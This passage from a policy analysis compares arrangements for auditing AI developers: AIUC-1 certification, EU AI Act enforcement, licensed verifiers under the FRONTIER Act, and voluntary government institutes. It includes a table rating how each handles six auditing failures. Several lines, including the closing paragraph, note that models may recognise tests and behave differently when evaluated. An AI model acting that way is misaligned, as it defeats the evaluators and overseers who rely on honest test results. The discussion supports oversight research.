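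The voice-software company ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests. CFO Dive reports that the accounting firm KPMG's aIQ Capture platform went through more than 900, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. KPMG's certificate covers that one platform, not all of KPMG's AI, so a buyer would have to check its scope, just as a software customer had to check which development centre had earned level 5.

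In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the vendor decides what counts as one. The vendor also chooses the auditor. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also helps clients prepare, like the consultancies that improved a software company's process before rating it.

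AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. In ElevenLabs' announcement, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says "leading insurers" offer cover to certified companies. To use invented figures, if AIUC earned $100,000 from a client and bore 10% of a $500,000 loss, it would still be $50,000 ahead after certifying a bad agent. A buyer could ask AIUC for the real figures.

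AIUC and the AICPA call their joint offering of October 2026 the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2. The AICPA, an established professional body, governs SOC 2, but that does not make anyone independent of AIUC responsible for checking AIUC's tests.

AIUC accredits several firms besides Schellman. Sensiba, itself provisionally accredited, lists BDO and Grant Thornton among them. Those two had the highest failure rates of the six large firms in the PCAOB's 2025 inspections. The inspections covered financial audits, so they are only weak evidence about the firms' work on AI. They are still a reason for someone to inspect that work too.

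AIUC-1 is also designed for particular agents in particular uses. An insurer deciding whether to cover a customer-service agent does not need to know whether the company that trained the model protects the model's weights or uses a more dangerous model internally. The certificate may be useful to someone buying an agent, but it cannot replace an audit of a frontier AI developer.

### Government evaluators with and without legal powers

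The European Commission can examine a model without the developer's invitation. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92, it can demand documents and, if these aren't enough to determine whether a company has complied, evaluate the model. It can ask for technical access, including to source code. It can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists.

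The European Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, which gives Europe a legal way to assign a developer an evaluator it did not choose. The reformed system in Gujarat also assigned evaluators instead of letting the firms being evaluated choose them.

The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for supplying misleading information, which helps protect against staged evidence. Private auditors don't have this power.

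The Act has a significant gap for frontier AI. It exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and a company could argue that this exemption covers its internal models. The enforcement powers are only four months old and have almost no track record.

The British and American institutes depend on developers' cooperation. King notes that the US institute, CAISI, has no legal authority to regulate. Developers may share more with an evaluator that cannot punish them, and they have already fixed problems that the institutes' tests found. But a developer can refuse access, and it is most likely to do so when it has something to hide.

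### How each arrangement handles the six failures

In the table, (E) marks a judgement based on evidence of how people behaved under the arrangement or a similar one, and (A) marks one based only on the rules or proposals. The column on licensed verifiers covers California's law and the federal bill. The column on government evaluators covers only the EU, because the voluntary institutes cannot require anything of developers.

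| Failure | Auditor hired under a pledge | Accredited auditors and a public board | Licensed verifiers | Certification tied to insurance | Government evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Weak: developers have largely set the terms of outside evaluations (E) | Partial: a board could require whole-company audits, but auditors can't yet confirm the list of models (A) | Partial: the federal bill covers internal models; California's law leaves scope open (A) | Weak: the vendor picks the agent, and KPMG's certificate covers one platform (E) | Partial: officials can demand access, but the law exempts work before release (A) |
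| Stale results | Weak: the deadlines cover hiring an auditor, not repeating the audit (A) | Partial: findings could lapse after a major change, if someone reports it (A) | Partial: the federal bill requires prompt updates; California's law sets no interval (A) | Partial: tests recur every three months, but an agent can change in a day (A) | Partial: officials can test again, but no schedule obliges them to (A) |
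| Staged evidence | Weak: reviewers have relied heavily on the developer's own information (E) | Partial: PCAOB inspectors do find audits with too little evidence (E) | Partial: verifiers under the federal bill can demand unredacted records and access to staff (A) | Partial: AIUC runs its own tests, but documents alone can satisfy some controls (A) | Partial: fines deter misleading answers, but models may recognise tests (A) |
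| Client's choice of auditor | Weak: auditors whom factories chose in Gujarat filed false readings (E) | Partial: standard terms would limit shopping, but developers would still choose (A) | Weak: developers choose, and Gujarat's unreliable auditors were certified too (E) | Partial: the vendor picks the auditor but can't avoid AIUC's tests (A) | Strong: developers have no choice, a central part of Gujarat's successful reform (E) |
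| Unchecked auditors | Weak: the accord provides for no inspection of auditors (A) | Strong: PCAOB inspectors have found many faulty audits (E) | Partial: federal officials could order repeat assessments and revoke licences (A) | Weak: AIUC accredits the auditors of its own standard (A) | Weak: courts can review fines, but nobody routinely repeats the tests (A) |
| Badge unrelated to outcomes | Weak: a signed contract is enough to meet the deadline (A) | Weak: inspectors judge the audit, not whether the developer causes less harm (A) | Partial: a federal verifier could lose its licence if models it approved proved unsafe (A) | Partial: losses cost the insurer money, but only for harms it covers (A) | Partial: officials issue orders, not badges, but nobody has compared their findings with later harm (A) |

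Only 8 of the 30 judgements rest on evidence, and for 5 of those the evidence comes from financial or pollution auditing. The accord does worst in the comparison, but it is the only arrangement due to give all six developers an auditor this month.

The two strong ratings are in different columns, which suggests combining the arrangements. A public body could assign a licensed auditor to each developer, and a separate body could inspect the auditors' work. The Commission could assign auditors under existing law by appointing outside experts. In the United States, Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act so that the Commerce Department chose each developer's verifier. The Gujarat experiment suggests this small change to the bill could make a large difference, especially alongside a fixed fee and repeat assessments.

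### Objections to stricter arrangements

Business groups told California legislators that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent" and lacked the resources for such complicated work. They were right that there are too few qualified people, and setting a deadline does not fix that. The FRONTIER Act allows for the shortage by letting verifiers subcontract specialist work, for which they remain responsible. It also gives the largest developers a year to hire a verifier, starting when the government licenses the first one with capacity for a client. A government unwilling to license anyone could therefore postpone the assessments indefinitely.

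Developers also worry about secrecy. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported industry objections to the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier draft of the federal bill. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require their compliance auditors to work on company premises and forbid them to copy files. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive to share directly, but the auditor would then need a way to check the summary.

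Secrecy is a weaker reason for controlling what auditors conclude. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal, as quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would generally let evaluators publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the developer treated them. That is a better model for future contracts than the veto Anthropic held over METR's October review.

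A fixed audit cost of several hundred thousand dollars could ruin a small company. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte therefore stresses that the FRONTIER Act requires assessments only of companies with substantial spending on AI. Yearly audits for three years at $600,000 each, the top of the estimate for AAL-1, would cost $1.8 million, or 0.18% of the $1 billion a company must have spent over three years before it needs an audit.

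The thresholds may exempt too many companies. King points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid the stricter assessment because it had no revenue. The bill also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and officials could raise that computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some would fall outside the law. King wants either revenue or spending to be enough to trigger the stricter assessment, and wants officials to be able to lower the computing threshold as well as raise it.

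Small companies could still face higher costs from overlapping state laws. The trade association TechNet made this complaint about SB 813, and under the final law the agency must accept equivalent audits where practicable. Market pressure may be harder to limit. If large customers start to demand AIUC-1, a small vendor may have to buy it even though no law requires it.

A body under public control can be captured by the companies or politicians it is supposed to resist. The advocacy group Encode objected that California's governor would have appointed most members of the proposed AI commission. The law that replaced that proposal requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers have useful knowledge, but they have a reason to prefer standards that their employers already meet.

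A government can reduce this danger by sending audit reports to several bodies with different interests. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could request the reports, and the Government Accountability Office would study the verifiers' independence every year. An official who wanted to bury a critical report would then have to persuade more people to ignore it. But the Commerce Department would license the verifiers, and the president appoints its leaders, so verifiers might still hesitate to criticise a company the president favours.

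The last objection is that official standards go out of date. A test that challenges today's models may be too easy for next year's, and a law that names the test could force auditors to keep using it. Fathom argues that the FRONTIER Act avoids this by setting a goal and letting competing verifiers choose their methods. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete.

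This flexibility makes results harder to compare, and a developer could choose the verifier with the easiest tests. Regulators could require a small set of common tests, replace them often and let verifiers add their own.

### Where the software comparison breaks down

Thousands of organizations buy software process appraisals, while only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. With so few companies to audit, failure rates mean little and auditors depend more on each client, but close supervision becomes possible. Observing a tenth of the 5,120 CMMI appraisals in 2025 would have meant attending 512 of them, whereas a public body could send an observer to every audit of a leading AI developer.

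AI models can also harm people who are not the developer's customers. A company that hired a bad software supplier usually suffered for it, so buyers had a reason to check whether the supplier deserved its rating, even if many did not. But a customer may be happy with an AI model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon, so customer demand is unlikely to produce strict enough audits. In this respect, AI developers are more like the polluting factories of Gujarat than like software suppliers, because the people living near the factories were not their customers.

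The FRONTIER Act raises the same difficulty because it treats a developer's safety measures as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A verifier could pass a dangerous model because it is very useful, although the people who benefit may not be the ones in danger. Appraisers of software processes never had to make such a judgement, and a private firm chosen by the developer probably should not make it.

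The three-year limit on ratings was a rough but workable fix for software suppliers, but no practical schedule of full audits could keep up with AI products that change every week. But auditors can rerun many AI tests automatically, which was never possible with interviews about a software process. Frequent small checks may therefore be cheaper for AI than they were for software, at least for the parts of an audit that a computer can perform.

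The comparison with software appraisal is least useful for models that behave differently when tested. The remedies from software appraisal all address people's conduct, so an honest developer can hire an honest, well-supervised auditor and still get the wrong answer about such a model. None of the five arrangements solves this, but an auditor who does not depend on the developer for the next contract can more easily report that a test was inconclusive.
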